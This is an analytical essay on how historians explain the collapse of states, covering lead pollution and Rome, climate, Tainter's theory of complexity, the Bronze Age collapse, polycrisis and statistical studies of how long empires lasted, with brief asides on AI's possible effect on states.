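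McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2025), in *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline*, studied lead in the air instead. Roman smelters released lead when they extracted silver from ore, and the wind carried some of it to the Arctic, where it fell with the snow. The researchers measured the lead in three ice cores from Greenland and the Russian Arctic, year by year from 500 BC to AD 600. They ran an atmospheric model backwards to estimate how much lead the smelters had emitted, then forwards to estimate how much of it was in the air over each part of the empire.

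Nobody knows how much each mine emitted, so McConnell and colleagues modelled two extremes. Lead emissions were about 4,200 tonnes a year if they all came from Rio Tinto in Spain, and about 3,000 if every known mine contributed equally. The researchers then used modern studies of children to estimate blood lead from lead in the air, and IQ loss from blood lead. In both cases, they estimated that young children had roughly 2.4 micrograms more lead per decilitre of blood than the natural level of about 1, and lost between 2.5 and 3 IQ points across most of the empire. They regard this as a minimum because it leaves out lead from pipes, pots and contaminated soil.

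The study makes a good case that the lead was there and did harm. To show that lead brought down the state, in Mackie's terms, someone would also have to show that it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to bring the empire down, and that this set is what brought it down in the fifth century. The dates make that difficult. Lead in the ice was high during the Pax Romana, the two centuries when the empire was richest and most secure, and fell sharply with an epidemic that began in 165. The western empire lasted another three hundred years.

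A comparison with the United States also suggests that lead alone was not enough to ruin Rome. In the late 1970s, American children had an average blood lead level of 15.2 micrograms per decilitre, more than four times the Roman estimate. McConnell and colleagues estimate that this lowered their IQ by about nine points, yet the United States did not collapse. Modern medicine and schools may have softened the effect, but it is hard to see why a loss a third as large would have ruined Rome.

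Lead may still have made a smaller contribution, but experts disagree. Smithsonian magazine's *Ancient Romans Breathed in Enough Lead to Lower Their IQs, Study Finds* quotes the health scientist Bruce Lanphear, who is "quite convinced" that lead was one factor among several. The neurobiologist Caleb Finch says that widespread cognitive decline doesn't fit the empire's huge productivity when it was producing the most lead. Joe McConnell leaves the question to epidemiologists, historians and archaeologists.

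McConnell and colleagues suggest that lead may have harmed Rome indirectly. Lead can weaken the immune system, and they find it "intriguing" that the epidemic of 165 followed nearly two centuries of heavy exposure. If lead made that epidemic deadlier, it contributed to Rome's troubles through another cause. So far the suggestion rests on one epidemic that followed one period of pollution, which could easily be a coincidence.

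### Climate and disease

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the historian Kyle Harper treats climate and disease as major causes of the empire's decline. He argues that warm, wet and stable weather helped the empire grow until about 150, after which the climate became less reliable and eventually colder. Three great epidemics struck, beginning in 165, around 249 and in 541. DNA from victims' teeth has confirmed that the last was bubonic plague. Harper also thinks that drought on the steppe may have driven the Huns west. If it did, climate contributed to the cause that Heather puts first.

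John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, and five colleagues replied to Harper in the journal *History Compass* in 2018. They accept that climate and disease affected the empire, but argue that Harper overstated what the climate records and written sources can support, and gave too little weight to how governments and communities responded. A drought may ruin one state but do little harm to another that has full granaries and good roads, so the weather alone can't explain the different outcomes.

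The timing of the epidemics supports Haldon and his colleagues, at least for the West. The empire recovered from the epidemics of the second and third centuries, so they were not enough to end it. The plague of 541 came 65 years after Odoacer's coup and can't have helped to cause it. Harper, however, is explaining a longer fall, to which plague could plausibly have contributed. That fall runs to the seventh century, when the eastern empire lost Syria and Egypt to Arab armies.

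The link between drought and the Huns is the least secure part of the argument. Ammianus Marcellinus, a Roman historian who wrote within a generation of their arrival, attributed their attacks to greed for plunder. He knew little about the steppe and could easily have missed a drought. Even a well-dated drought would show only that the Huns had a reason to move, not why they went towards Europe or why the western Roman government coped so badly with the peoples they displaced.

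### Diminishing returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter explains collapse without relying on any particular disaster. He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, roads, laws and specialists, all of which take resources to maintain. The early additions bring large benefits because a society deals with the easy problems first. Later additions take as many resources or more and bring smaller benefits. Eventually the society spends heavily just to maintain its position and has little left for an emergency.

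An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that each layer of government costs a state 10 a year, and that the first layer brings in 30 a year, the second 20, the third 12, the fourth 8 and the fifth 4. With three layers, the state takes in 62 and spends 30, leaving a surplus of 32. With five, it takes in 74 and spends 50, leaving 24. If a disaster then costs the state 25 in one year, it still has 7 left with three layers but is 1 short with five.

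The disaster could be an invasion, a bad harvest, an epidemic or a civil war, since all that matters is how much of the state's resources it uses up. The same mechanism can therefore have many triggers. States add the fourth and fifth layers, which cost more than they bring in, partly because they have to act quickly. An emperor with Goths at the frontier can't wait to find out whether another regiment will pay for itself. The officials who benefit from a new department also don't bear its full cost, and layers are much easier to add than to remove.

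Tainter applies this to Rome. The early conquests were so profitable that in 167 BC, after seizing the treasure of the kings of Macedon, Rome stopped levying its direct tax on citizens in Italy. Once the empire had no rich neighbours left to conquer cheaply, it had to pay for garrisons and officials out of each year's harvest. Emperors met emergencies by putting less silver in the coins, and by the late 260s the main silver coin was less than 5 per cent silver. From the end of the third century, their successors raised taxes to support a larger army and bureaucracy. Tainter thinks many peasants came to see little reason to defend a government that cost them so much.

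Tainter's theory of diminishing returns on complexity would explain why the Roman empire survived the shocks of the third century but not those of the fifth. But nobody has measured the returns directly, and if the only sign that a state had passed the point of diminishing returns is that it fell, no evidence could prove the theory wrong. Heather's evidence of a prosperous fourth-century countryside is a problem for the theory, since crushing taxes should have left abandoned farms. So is the survival of the eastern empire, which had much the same army and bureaucracy. Tainter can reply that the East was richer and so had more surplus to lose, but in that case complexity alone didn't decide the outcome.

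### Leaders who stopped governing

Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020) argue in *Moral Collapse and State Failure* that the decisive cause of decline lay at the top of government. They scored thirty premodern states on the quality of their government, including fair taxation, public services, punishment of corrupt officials and limits on the ruler's power. The main policies of well-governed states lasted 166 years on average, compared with 152 in more authoritarian states, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But when well-governed states fell, they tended to suffer greater losses of population and farming.

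The study describes four such polities: Ming China, Mughal India, Rome under the early emperors, and the Republic of Venice. Blanton and colleagues trace each decline to leaders who abandoned the principles that had made the state work. A Ming emperor of the sixteenth century neglected government for Taoist ceremonies and alchemy. The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb gave up religious neutrality and taxed Hindus more than Muslims. The Roman emperor Commodus preferred performing as a gladiator to governing. In Venice in the 1620s, the family of the doge, the head of state, openly broke the laws meant to restrain it, and the governing council did little in response.

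These states were vulnerable because they depended on ordinary people for taxes, labour and military service. People cooperated as long as they trusted their rulers to meet their obligations in return. When people lost that trust, revenue fell, services failed, corruption spread, and people had even less reason to pay. An autocrat with his own mines or estates could behave badly with less harm to his rule, because he depended less on his subjects and they expected little from him. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about AI because they think machines could end states' dependence on ordinary people.

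The mechanism is plausible, but the four cases can't show how often it operates, because Blanton and colleagues chose them as examples in which leaders seemed to be the primary cause. They say that causes varied across the larger sample. In a follow-up, *Political Collapse* (Blanton, Feinman and colleagues, 2024), they go further, calling the collapses sudden and reporting that they found no outside cause such as drought, epidemic or conquest by a stronger enemy. They add that three of the four polities did fall to conquerors, but only after their governments had weakened considerably.

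Their own dates make it hard to accept that the declines were sudden. The Ming dynasty lasted until 1644, nearly eighty years after the death of the emperor who preferred alchemy to governing, and Venice remained a republic for some 170 years after the scandal over the doge. Outside causes are also easy to find. Commodus came to power in 180, after an epidemic that McConnell and colleagues say killed five to ten million people. Venice was losing trade to Atlantic routes and suffered epidemics from the 1630s. Drought and disease struck northern China in the last years of the Ming.

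Blanton and colleagues end their Roman case in 192, when Commodus died, so they explain the end of a well-run monarchy and the disorder of the third century. The western government survived for almost three hundred more years. They call the leaders' failure inexplicable. Goldsworthy starts from nearly the same date, but he describes civil wars that gave later emperors an understandable reason to govern badly, since those who paid attention to anything but their own safety often died.

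### Tests and remedies

A single-cause account gives critics a definite claim to test. Gilfillan named a poison, a class of victims and a period, so historians could check whether aristocrats ate from lead and whether the dates fitted. If an author lists twenty causes and one is refuted, the other nineteen remain. Good evidence often exists only because somebody made a narrow claim worth testing, and the long argument over lead is part of the reason researchers study how much of it Roman children breathed.

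Such an account may also suggest a remedy. In a statement from the Field Museum (2020), Richard Blanton described the failure of leadership as "an internal factor that might have been manageable if properly anticipated". If that is right, a state can protect itself with rules for removing bad rulers and a council willing to enforce them. Venice had such rules for centuries, and Blanton and colleagues think they may help explain why good government lasted longer there than in the other three states.

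A remedy aimed at one cause works only if the outcome depended on that cause. A bribe that kept Odoacer loyal in 476 would have saved Romulus Augustulus for a while, but the next unpaid army could have deposed him. Duvenaud has the same kind of doubt about relying on obedient AI systems.

Single-cause accounts also tend to stop tracing causes at a convenient point. Heather could stop at the Huns, go back to the drought that Harper suspects, or go back further to the Roman policies that strengthened the peoples beyond the frontier. The events themselves don't determine where to stop, and each stopping point suggests a different lesson, about border defence, the climate or foreign policy.

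The most common mistake in defending a single-cause explanation is to change the claim when it is criticized. If someone says that lead destroyed Rome, critics will point out that the empire flourished when lead pollution in the air was at its peak. The usual reply is that lead weakened the Romans in ways that mattered later, when other troubles came. That may be true, but it is a much weaker claim, and it is hard to test with the ice-core records of pollution that could count against the original one.

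## What it means to say that a decline had many causes

Alexander Demandt collected 210 explanations of Rome's fall from centuries of writing and listed them alphabetically. An English version, the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, runs from "Abolition of gods" to "Vulgarization". It includes the Huns, civil war, lead poisoning, gout, public baths and Bolshevization.

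Laudator Temporis Acti's *Explanations for the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (2020), a blog post, quotes Bryan Ward-Perkins, who found the list of explanations "remarkable and fascinating". Ward-Perkins picks out Hyperthermia, an ailment of people who spent too long in overheated baths, and suggests that it could have caused another item, Impotenz. The English version mistakenly has "Hypothermia", the opposite condition, but the list looks no less plausible with the error.

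Many of the other items are also opposites, such as centralization and decentralization, asceticism and hedonism, pacifism and militarism, and impoverishment and prosperity. Some nearly repeat each other, such as "Epidemics" and "Plagues". Some may have caused others. For example, a loss of population could explain a lack of recruits, which could explain why Rome hired mercenaries. Number 37, "Concatenation of misfortunes", is a theory about how other items came together. The historian J. B. Bury held such a view. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) reports that Joseph Tainter took Bury to mean that the collapse "was just bad luck".

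Cutting the list to its best items would not make it an explanation. Suppose two historians agree that the Huns, civil war and lost taxes all helped to end the western empire. One may think the West would have survived if any one of the three had been absent, and the other that any one alone would have destroyed it. They accept the same list but disagree about how the causes combined, and therefore about what a wiser emperor could have done.

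### Joint, redundant and reinforcing causes

Joint causes produce an outcome only together, so removing any one of them prevents it. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a disease that needs a carrier, as malaria needs mosquitoes. Getting rid of the mosquitoes stops an outbreak even if the germ is still around.

Redundant causes would each produce the outcome alone, so removing only one doesn't prevent it. A besieged town that has run out of both food and water will surrender even if a convoy brings food but no water. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By that test, neither hunger nor thirst caused the surrender, because either one would have been enough without the other. The test has to be applied to both together, since a town with food and water could have held on.

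Reinforcing causes strengthen one another. In Peter Heather's account of the fifth century, losing provinces reduced tax revenue, which shrank the army, which led to the loss of more provinces. Removing one such cause also weakens the others, so it can have a larger effect than removing an isolated cause of the same size, but the effect depends heavily on timing. New money for the army might have broken this circle in 410, but by 470 the emperor had few provinces left to defend.

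Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe a society as overloaded when the stress on it exceeds its capacity to cope. They associate joint causes with stresses that multiply each other's effects, and redundant causes with stresses that simply add up. But stresses that add up can also be joint causes. If a state can cope with 10 units of stress, a drought of 6 units and an invasion of 6 units would bring it down together, though neither would do so alone. If each were 12 units, either would be enough. If a drought, an invasion and a civil war were 6 units each, stopping one would leave 12 and the state would still fall, but stopping two would save it.

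Whether causes are joint or redundant therefore depends partly on how strong the state is. If the state raised its capacity from 10 to 15, perhaps with bigger granaries and a fuller treasury, a drought of severity 12 would no longer be enough by itself to cause decline. Drought and invasion would have to strike together. Reserves protect a state even when nobody can prevent either disaster.

The types can also mix. Homer-Dixon and colleagues give the formula "(X or Y) and Z", which has the same structure as Mackie's account of the house fire. For example, either a drought or an invasion might have destroyed a kingdom, but only after a civil war had weakened it. Preventing the drought would then have left the kingdom exposed to invasion, while preventing the civil war would have protected it from both.

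### The arithmetic of many causes

How likely a state is to fall depends heavily on how the causes combine. Suppose that it will fall only if five events all happen, that each is 80 per cent likely, and that none affects the others. The chance of a fall is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, even though each event is likely. If the government can prevent one of them, the chance drops to zero, and if it can only halve the likelihood of one, the chance drops to about 16 per cent.

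Now suppose that there are five independent routes to a fall, each sufficient and each only 10 per cent likely. The chance of escaping all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance of a fall is about 41 per cent. If a government worked hard and closed one route completely, the chance of a fall would still be 34 per cent.

These figures assume that the causes are independent, and in real states they rarely are. A bad drought might bring famine, revolt and invasion in the same year, while in other years the state faces none of them. When causes tend to occur together, a fall is less likely if any one of them is enough, and more likely if all of them are necessary. If the five routes always occurred together, the chance of a fall would be 10 per cent instead of 41. If the five necessary steps always occurred together, the chance would be 80 per cent instead of 33.

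Because of the same ambiguity, a longer list of causes can make a fall either more or less likely. Adding a sixth necessary step, again 80 per cent likely, would lower the chance of a fall from 33 to 26 per cent, while adding a sixth route, again 10 per cent likely, would raise it from 41 to 47 per cent. Someone who adds an item to a list of dangers usually means to make the danger look greater, but if all the items are necessary, the addition lowers the probability.

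Feedback requires a different calculation, one that measures how far damage spreads. Suppose three systems, such as a state's trade, tax collection and army, each pass on a share g of any damage they suffer to each of the other two. If g is 0.3 and a shock does 100 units of damage to trade, then tax collection and the army lose 30 each, or 60 in total. Each of those two then passes on 9 to each of the other systems, which adds 36. The next round adds 21.6, and with further rounds the total, including the initial 100, approaches 250.

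Each round is 2g times the size of the one before, so the total damage is the first shock multiplied by 1 + 2g + (2g)² + (2g)³ and so on. If g is below 0.5, this series adds up to 1/(1 − 2g). At g = 0.3 the total is 2.5 times the first shock, and at g = 0.45 it is 10 times. If g is 0.5 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, and the total grows without limit. In a real state the damage would stop when nothing was left to lose, or earlier if people repaired things faster than they broke.

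When g is 0.45, nine tenths of the damage comes from the links between the systems. A historian who looked for a shock as large as the collapse would not find one. Cutting the links would help more than reducing the first shock. Shielding the army completely, so that it neither suffered damage nor passed any on, would lower the total from 10 times the first shock to 1.8 times, while halving the first shock would only halve the total. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to set off similar feedback between the economy, the state and culture.

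### The end of the Late Bronze Age

The collapse that historians most often blame on many causes happened around 1200 BC in the eastern Mediterranean. Egypt, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and smaller kingdoms depended on one another's trade. They needed tin to make bronze, and much of it came from as far away as Afghanistan. The port of Ugarit, on the Syrian coast, handled much of this trade. By about 1100 BC the Hittite Empire and the Mycenaean palaces were gone, Ugarit lay in ruins, and the Greeks had stopped writing.

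For a long time the usual explanation for the Bronze Age collapse was the Sea Peoples, raiders and migrants whom the pharaoh Ramesses III claimed to have defeated. The Justice's *Visiting scholar looks at the collapse of the Bronze Age civilizations* (2017) outlines the traditional story, in which drought led to famine in the Sea Peoples' homelands, famine drove them to migrate, and their migration cut the trade routes on which everyone else relied. Several things go wrong in this story, but each follows from the one before, so the story traces the collapse to a single cause, the drought.

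Scholars have also blamed rebellions, earthquakes, and droughts in the kingdoms themselves. When asked which theory he would choose, the archaeologist Eric Cline, author of *1177 B.C.* (2014), indicated that he accepted all of them, according to The Justice. He thinks that one of these stresses alone rarely destroys a civilization, but that together they made a "perfect storm".

Cline has described the storm in more than one way. In a passage from his book quoted in Brewminate's *The Ancient Mediterranean Bronze Age Collapse*, he suggests that people could perhaps have survived an earthquake or a drought, but not earthquake, drought and invaders in quick succession. This makes the disasters joint causes, which could be unrelated to each other. In an interview, World History Encyclopedia's *The Mysterious Bronze Age Collapse with Eric Cline*, he describes each catastrophe as "amplifying and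 multiplying the effects of the previous ones", which makes them reinforcing causes. He also writes of a domino effect, in which the fall of one civilization brought down others. All three descriptions could be true, but they need different evidence. To support the first, it is enough to show that the disasters happened at about the same time, but the second also requires evidence that one made another worse, for example that famine made cities easier to attack.

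Resilience's *The Fall of the Mediterranean society during the Bronze age* objects that Cline has mistaken symptoms for causes. A patient with flu has several symptoms at once, but no doctor would blame coincidence. The article argues that collapse is too common in history for chance combinations of stresses to explain it well. The objection has some force, because drought could have caused famine, migration and revolt, in which case Cline's list contains fewer independent causes than it appears to. But drought does not cause earthquakes, so there may still be two or three independent causes.

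Cline has since worked with modellers on the domino effect. *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) modelled the trade and political links between these societies to examine how collapse might have spread. A radio station's summary, Talk 1200's *Professor Eric Cline's work explains that the 1177 BC collapse result* (2025), reports that the simultaneous fall of the Hittites and Ugarit was enough to bring down the whole network. This is more definite than "perfect storm" because it specifies which places mattered and that they had to fall together. But the result depends on which links the modellers included and how much damage each could carry, and surviving letters and trade goods provide only partial evidence of this. The same group's follow-up, *Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025), still presents the idea that the network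 amplified the threats as a hypothesis.

### Three dry years in Anatolia

Drought is the best-dated part of the Hittite collapse. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) examines juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. Trees in dry country grow narrow rings in dry years, so the timbers provide a record of drought spanning about a thousand years. About eighteen of the trees cover the year 1200 BC.

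Manning and colleagues used records from a modern weather station 17 kilometres from Gordion to decide how narrow a ring had to be to suggest a failed harvest. Between 1929 and 2009, 6.25 per cent of years there had less than 250 millimetres of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals. They therefore treated the narrowest 6.25 per cent of rings as signs of probable harvest failure. Three such rings came in a row, dated to 1198, 1197 and 1196 BC, give or take three years. The team also measured carbon in the wood of four trees. When trees close the pores in their leaves to save water, the proportion of heavier carbon in their wood rises. These measurements suggested a long dry period that peaked at about the same time.

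Farmers in the region generally stored enough food to get through one bad year, and Hattusa was too far from the sea for anyone to bring in grain in bulk by land. In Cyprus Mail's *Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire* (2023), Brita Lorentzen, one of the researchers, describes a probable sequence in which the stores ran out, the tax base collapsed, soldiers deserted in large numbers and people left in search of food. Excavations at Hattusa support the last step, suggesting that the royal administration emptied the city and left, and that somebody burned it only later. Historians had long assumed that attackers destroyed it.

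The steps in between are less certain, because Lorentzen infers from the drought that taxes were lost and that there were desertions. Written records also mention hunger too early for the three dry years to have caused it. Nine known texts mention famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands, and most or all of them seem to date from the thirteenth century BC, so the empire had apparently been coping with shortages for some time.

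The Hittite kingdom may also have survived a drought like this one before. The Gordion tree rings show another run of three very dry years, from 1494 to 1492 BC, when the kingdom was about 150 years old, and it lasted almost three more centuries. The earlier drought may have been milder around Hattusa. It also may not have begun a bad decade, as the later one did, when at least half of the twelve years from 1198 BC were among the driest fifth in the record. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to believe that three failed harvests were enough to end a healthy Hittite state.

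The drought and the end of the Hittite empire could have coincided by chance. The last known Hittite king came to the throne in about 1207 BC, and an Egyptian inscription from 1188 or 1177 lists the Hittites among the peoples whom the Sea Peoples had swept away. The empire therefore ended within a period of at most thirty years. Runs of three very dry years occur three times in the seven centuries analysed. If they fell at random, the chance of one falling in a given thirty-year period would be about one in eight. That is low enough to make the drought a plausible cause, but coincidences with those odds are common.

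Manning and colleagues conclude that the drought contributed to the collapse but was not its only cause, and admit that they can't establish direct causation. The drought does seem to have been a joint cause, but the other causes are harder to identify. The Hittites had rival branches of the royal family and hostile neighbours, but they had lived with both for centuries. There are hints in some texts that Ugarit, which had troubles of its own, held back grain that it might have sent to the Hittites. If so, hunger in one kingdom made hunger worse in another, which would be a case of feedback.

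### One regional collapse or several local ones

Some specialists doubt that there was a single event for Cline to explain. *The end of the Bronze Age*, an Effective Altruism Forum survey of the rival theories, notes that Bernard Knapp and Sturt Manning dismissed Cline's account in 2016. They argued that the changes happened at different times between the mid-thirteenth century BC and the end of the twelfth, and that the evidence is too ambiguous to separate causes from effects. Manning later led the tree-ring study, which makes a strong case for drought in one country but warns against assuming a "blanket collapse" across the region.

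The outcomes varied. Egypt lost its possessions in Canaan but kept its pharaohs. Assyria shrank and later became a much larger empire. A branch of the Hittite royal family went on ruling at Carchemish in Syria, and the Phoenician ports south of Ugarit did well once that competitor was gone. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt went further and denied that ancient civilizations ever collapse, if collapse means their complete end. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, replies that the Mycenaeans and the Hittites did collapse in this sense, even though some remnants survived.

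Cline is right about those two, but the variety still affects how many causes we count. Suppose that the Hittites fell to drought, Ugarit to raiders and a Mycenaean palace to an earthquake. A historian who describes these as one regional collapse will report three causes, though each place had only one. To show that the regional collapse had many causes, the historian would have to show that the disasters acted on the same places, or that damage spread from one place to another.

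Egypt fought the Sea Peoples too, and it survived. The Nile gave it some protection from the drought that ruined its neighbours' harvests, so its survival fits the view that invasion was dangerous mainly when combined with hunger. One case can't prove this, particularly since Egypt was also richer and easier to defend than most of the states that fell.

### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Homer-Dixon and colleagues apply similar ideas to the present. They think modern crises increasingly arrive together because economic activity has become very large relative to natural resources, societies are more closely connected, and they increasingly rely on the same technologies and institutions. Stress can build up slowly in several systems, tip each into sudden crisis, and then spread quickly through the connections between them. They call this pattern "synchronous failure" and dislike the phrase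 "perfect storm" because it implies that crises coincide by chance.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues' main example is 2008, when the financial crisis coincided with a spike in the price of oil. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 by June, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. They propose that the two crises interacted in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida, where many residents had shaky finances and long drives to work. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in June, more of these households defaulted on their mortgages, and the securities that banks had built on those mortgages lost value.

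If this account is right, defaults should have been worse where commutes were longer. The economist James Hamilton reported in 2009 that foreclosure rates did rise with distance from the centre in several American cities. But distant suburbs also had many new houses and financially stretched buyers, so they might have suffered most even without an oil shock. The timing is also a problem, because American house prices had been falling since 2006 and the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, before petrol reached $4. Expensive oil probably made the financial crisis worse, but it is much less clear that it was necessary for the crisis to happen.

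Food prices in the same period offer a clearer case of feedback. The average world price of food nearly doubled between 2006 and the middle of 2008, partly because of drought in Australia, expensive oil and the use of crops for fuel. Brazil, India, Vietnam and other countries then banned food exports to protect their own people, which raised prices further for everybody else and gave other governments a stronger reason to impose bans. But high prices also encouraged farmers to plant more, and production in the main wheat and maize exporting countries rose by 25 to 30 per cent the following year. The market spread the shortage but also helped to end it, so close connections do not always make things worse.

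More recently, researchers have used the word "polycrisis" for crises in several systems that are causally entangled and so do more harm together than they would have done separately. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became fashionable after the World Economic Forum's meeting in January 2023. A common example is the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the inflation that followed. Critics reply that the world has always had several troubles at once and does not need a new word for them. The Cascade Institute, where Homer-Dixon works, has helped to organise a special issue of the journal *Global Sustainability* on the idea, including a commentary on three debates about it.

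The concept is useful when it leads researchers to specify how crises are connected. Two crises may share an underlying stress, such as an ageing population that strains both hospitals and pensions. They may share a trigger, such as the invasion of Ukraine, which disrupted supplies of both gas and grain. One crisis may set off another, or each may keep making the other worse. These possibilities call for different responses, but a diagram that links every problem to every other doesn't distinguish between them. The World Economic Forum publishes maps of global risks whose links show which risks its respondents expect to occur together. Those links don't show that one risk causes another, so such a map, like Demandt's list, largely names factors without explaining how they affect one another.

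### Whether such accounts can be tested

Explanations with many causes can fit any outcome, and this is the most serious objection to them. Whether a kingdom falls or survives, a historian can say afterwards that its stresses did or did not exceed its capacity to cope. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of overload assumes some independent way to measure both stress and capacity. Historians usually have no such measures for ancient states. Tainter's theory of diminishing returns has the same problem with only one cause, but a long list of causes makes it worse. Ten possible causes, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations. With only a few dozen well-documented collapses to explain, historians can nearly always find a combination that fits.

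Such accounts are hard to criticize when their verbs are vague. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a research review, notes that studies of past collapses have often argued that climate change or extreme weather "compounded other stressors". That could mean that the climate was necessary for the collapse, that it would have been enough by itself, or that it only made a bad situation slightly worse, and hardly any discovery could refute all three.

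An explanation that lists several causes should also state how they combined. If drought and invasion jointly caused the Hittite collapse, the Hittites should have been able to survive either one alone, whereas if the two causes were redundant, either should have been fatal. The Hittites had survived invaders, plague, usurpers and probably a severe drought at different times in the previous four centuries. This counts strongly against the claim that any one of these was enough, and it fits the joint account. Evidence that drought and invasion had struck together in an earlier century without lasting harm would count against that account.

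Stating the order of events makes an account even easier to disprove, and therefore more informative. In Lorentzen's sequence, the harvests failed before the administration left Hattusa. If new evidence showed that the king had moved out by 1210 BC, the drought of 1198 BC could not have been the reason. The domino effect also implies an order, since a city that fell because it lost its trading partners must have fallen after they did.

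Historians can't run experiments on past states, so they have to rely on comparisons and dates, and Bronze Age dates are often too imprecise. The tree rings are accurate to within about three years. But archaeologists have dozens of radiocarbon dates from Megiddo, in what is now Israel, and still disagree about whether the Bronze Age city there ended in about 1177 BC or nearly fifty years later. They therefore can't tell whether Megiddo fell as part of a chain reaction or long after it was over.

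## What the life spans of states show about shocks and accumulated weakness

Evidence from a single fallen state rarely shows whether an outside shock destroyed a healthy state or brought down one that had been weakening for generations. Some researchers have therefore compared how long hundreds of states lasted. If states weaken as they age, older states should be more likely to fall than younger ones.

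### Constant and rising risk

Hazard is the chance that a state ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose that states never weaken, and that each state has a 0.5 per cent chance every year of suffering a disaster severe enough to end it. The hazard is then 0.5 per cent at every age. The chance of surviving two centuries is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and a thousand-year-old state has the same chance of surviving another two centuries. Statisticians call this pattern of life spans exponential.

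If weakness accumulates, the hazard might instead start at zero, climb steadily to 1 per cent at age 200 and stay there. About 37 per cent of states again reach 200, so we can't use that figure to tell the two cases apart. But the states fall at different times. With a constant hazard, 39 per cent fall in their first century, and 39 per cent of those that reach 200 fall in the next century. With the rising hazard, the figures are 22 and 63 per cent.

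### Empires that did not seem to age

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, examined 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600, using dates that Rein Taagepera had compiled in the 1970s. Their life spans followed a close to exponential distribution, with an average of about 220 years. This implies that an empire had roughly a 0.45 per cent chance of ending in any given year, whether it was 20 or 200 years old.

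*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average. If their life spans followed an exponential distribution, half should have ended by about 207 years, and the actual figure was 210. A statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential pattern (p = 0.71). As Ciliberti acknowledges, this doesn't prove that the pattern is exponential. He had also fitted the curve to the same data, which made the test easier to pass.

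Ciliberti also estimated each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then kept their full size until the end. Longer-lived empires shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives. Ciliberti thinks rare outside disasters, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis, probably brought large empires down.

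However, an empire can decay for decades before it loses territory. Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, built a mathematical model in which factions choose between accepting the existing order and taking on the losses of a rebellion. A little discontent does no harm until enough political inequality has built up, when it can trigger a sudden collapse. States in the model are least stable when their leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test this against real states, but their model shows that an empire that falls suddenly at its greatest extent could have been weakening for a long time.

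*The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, by Tony Harper, also supports constant hazard. Using Luke Kemp's 2019 list of 87 civilisations, Harper estimated a steady risk of 0.35 per cent a year. But he seems to have counted the survivors only about once a century, so he could hardly have detected a change in risk during a civilisation's first two hundred years.

### A risk that rose for two centuries

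Kemp later co-wrote the largest study of the question, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which reached the opposite conclusion. It used two databases: Kemp's own, MOROS, with 324 premodern states, and Seshat, with 291 polities. In both, a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it was founded and then levelled off.

The researchers compare this to ageing, but the risk for people keeps rising. According to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a release from the Santa Fe Institute, the human risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years after infancy, so few people pass 100. The risk for states levels off, so a few can last a thousand years or more. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in the release that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective,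 or not", depending on a society's internal condition.

With only 41 empires, Arbesman could easily have missed such a rise. But the larger study could also have found one that wasn't there, because historians know less about states that died young. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a kingdom that fell after ten years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Historians may also classify it as a revolt or an interlude, as they often do with England's eleven-year republic. Seshat mostly samples at hundred-year intervals, so it could miss a short-lived state that didn't span the turn of a century.

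An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the true hazard is 0.5 per cent at every age, but that historians know of only 20 per cent of the states that lasted 20 years. If their chance of knowing about a state rises with its life span in the way Wand assumes, they know of 43 per cent of those that lasted 50 years and 89 per cent of those that lasted 200. Among the known states, the hazard appears to be 0.13 per cent at age 20, 0.37 per cent at age 100 and 0.46 per cent at age 200, and then levels off just below 0.5 per cent. Scheffer and colleagues found a curve of the same shape, but the states in this example do not weaken as they age.

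Wand fitted a model of this kind to both databases. It did almost exactly as well as the model of ageing states for MOROS and slightly worse for Seshat. He doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing study, which had already acknowledged a bias against poorly documented states. But the study's rising curve is much weaker evidence of accumulated weakness than it first appears, at least until somebody can estimate how many short-lived states are missing.

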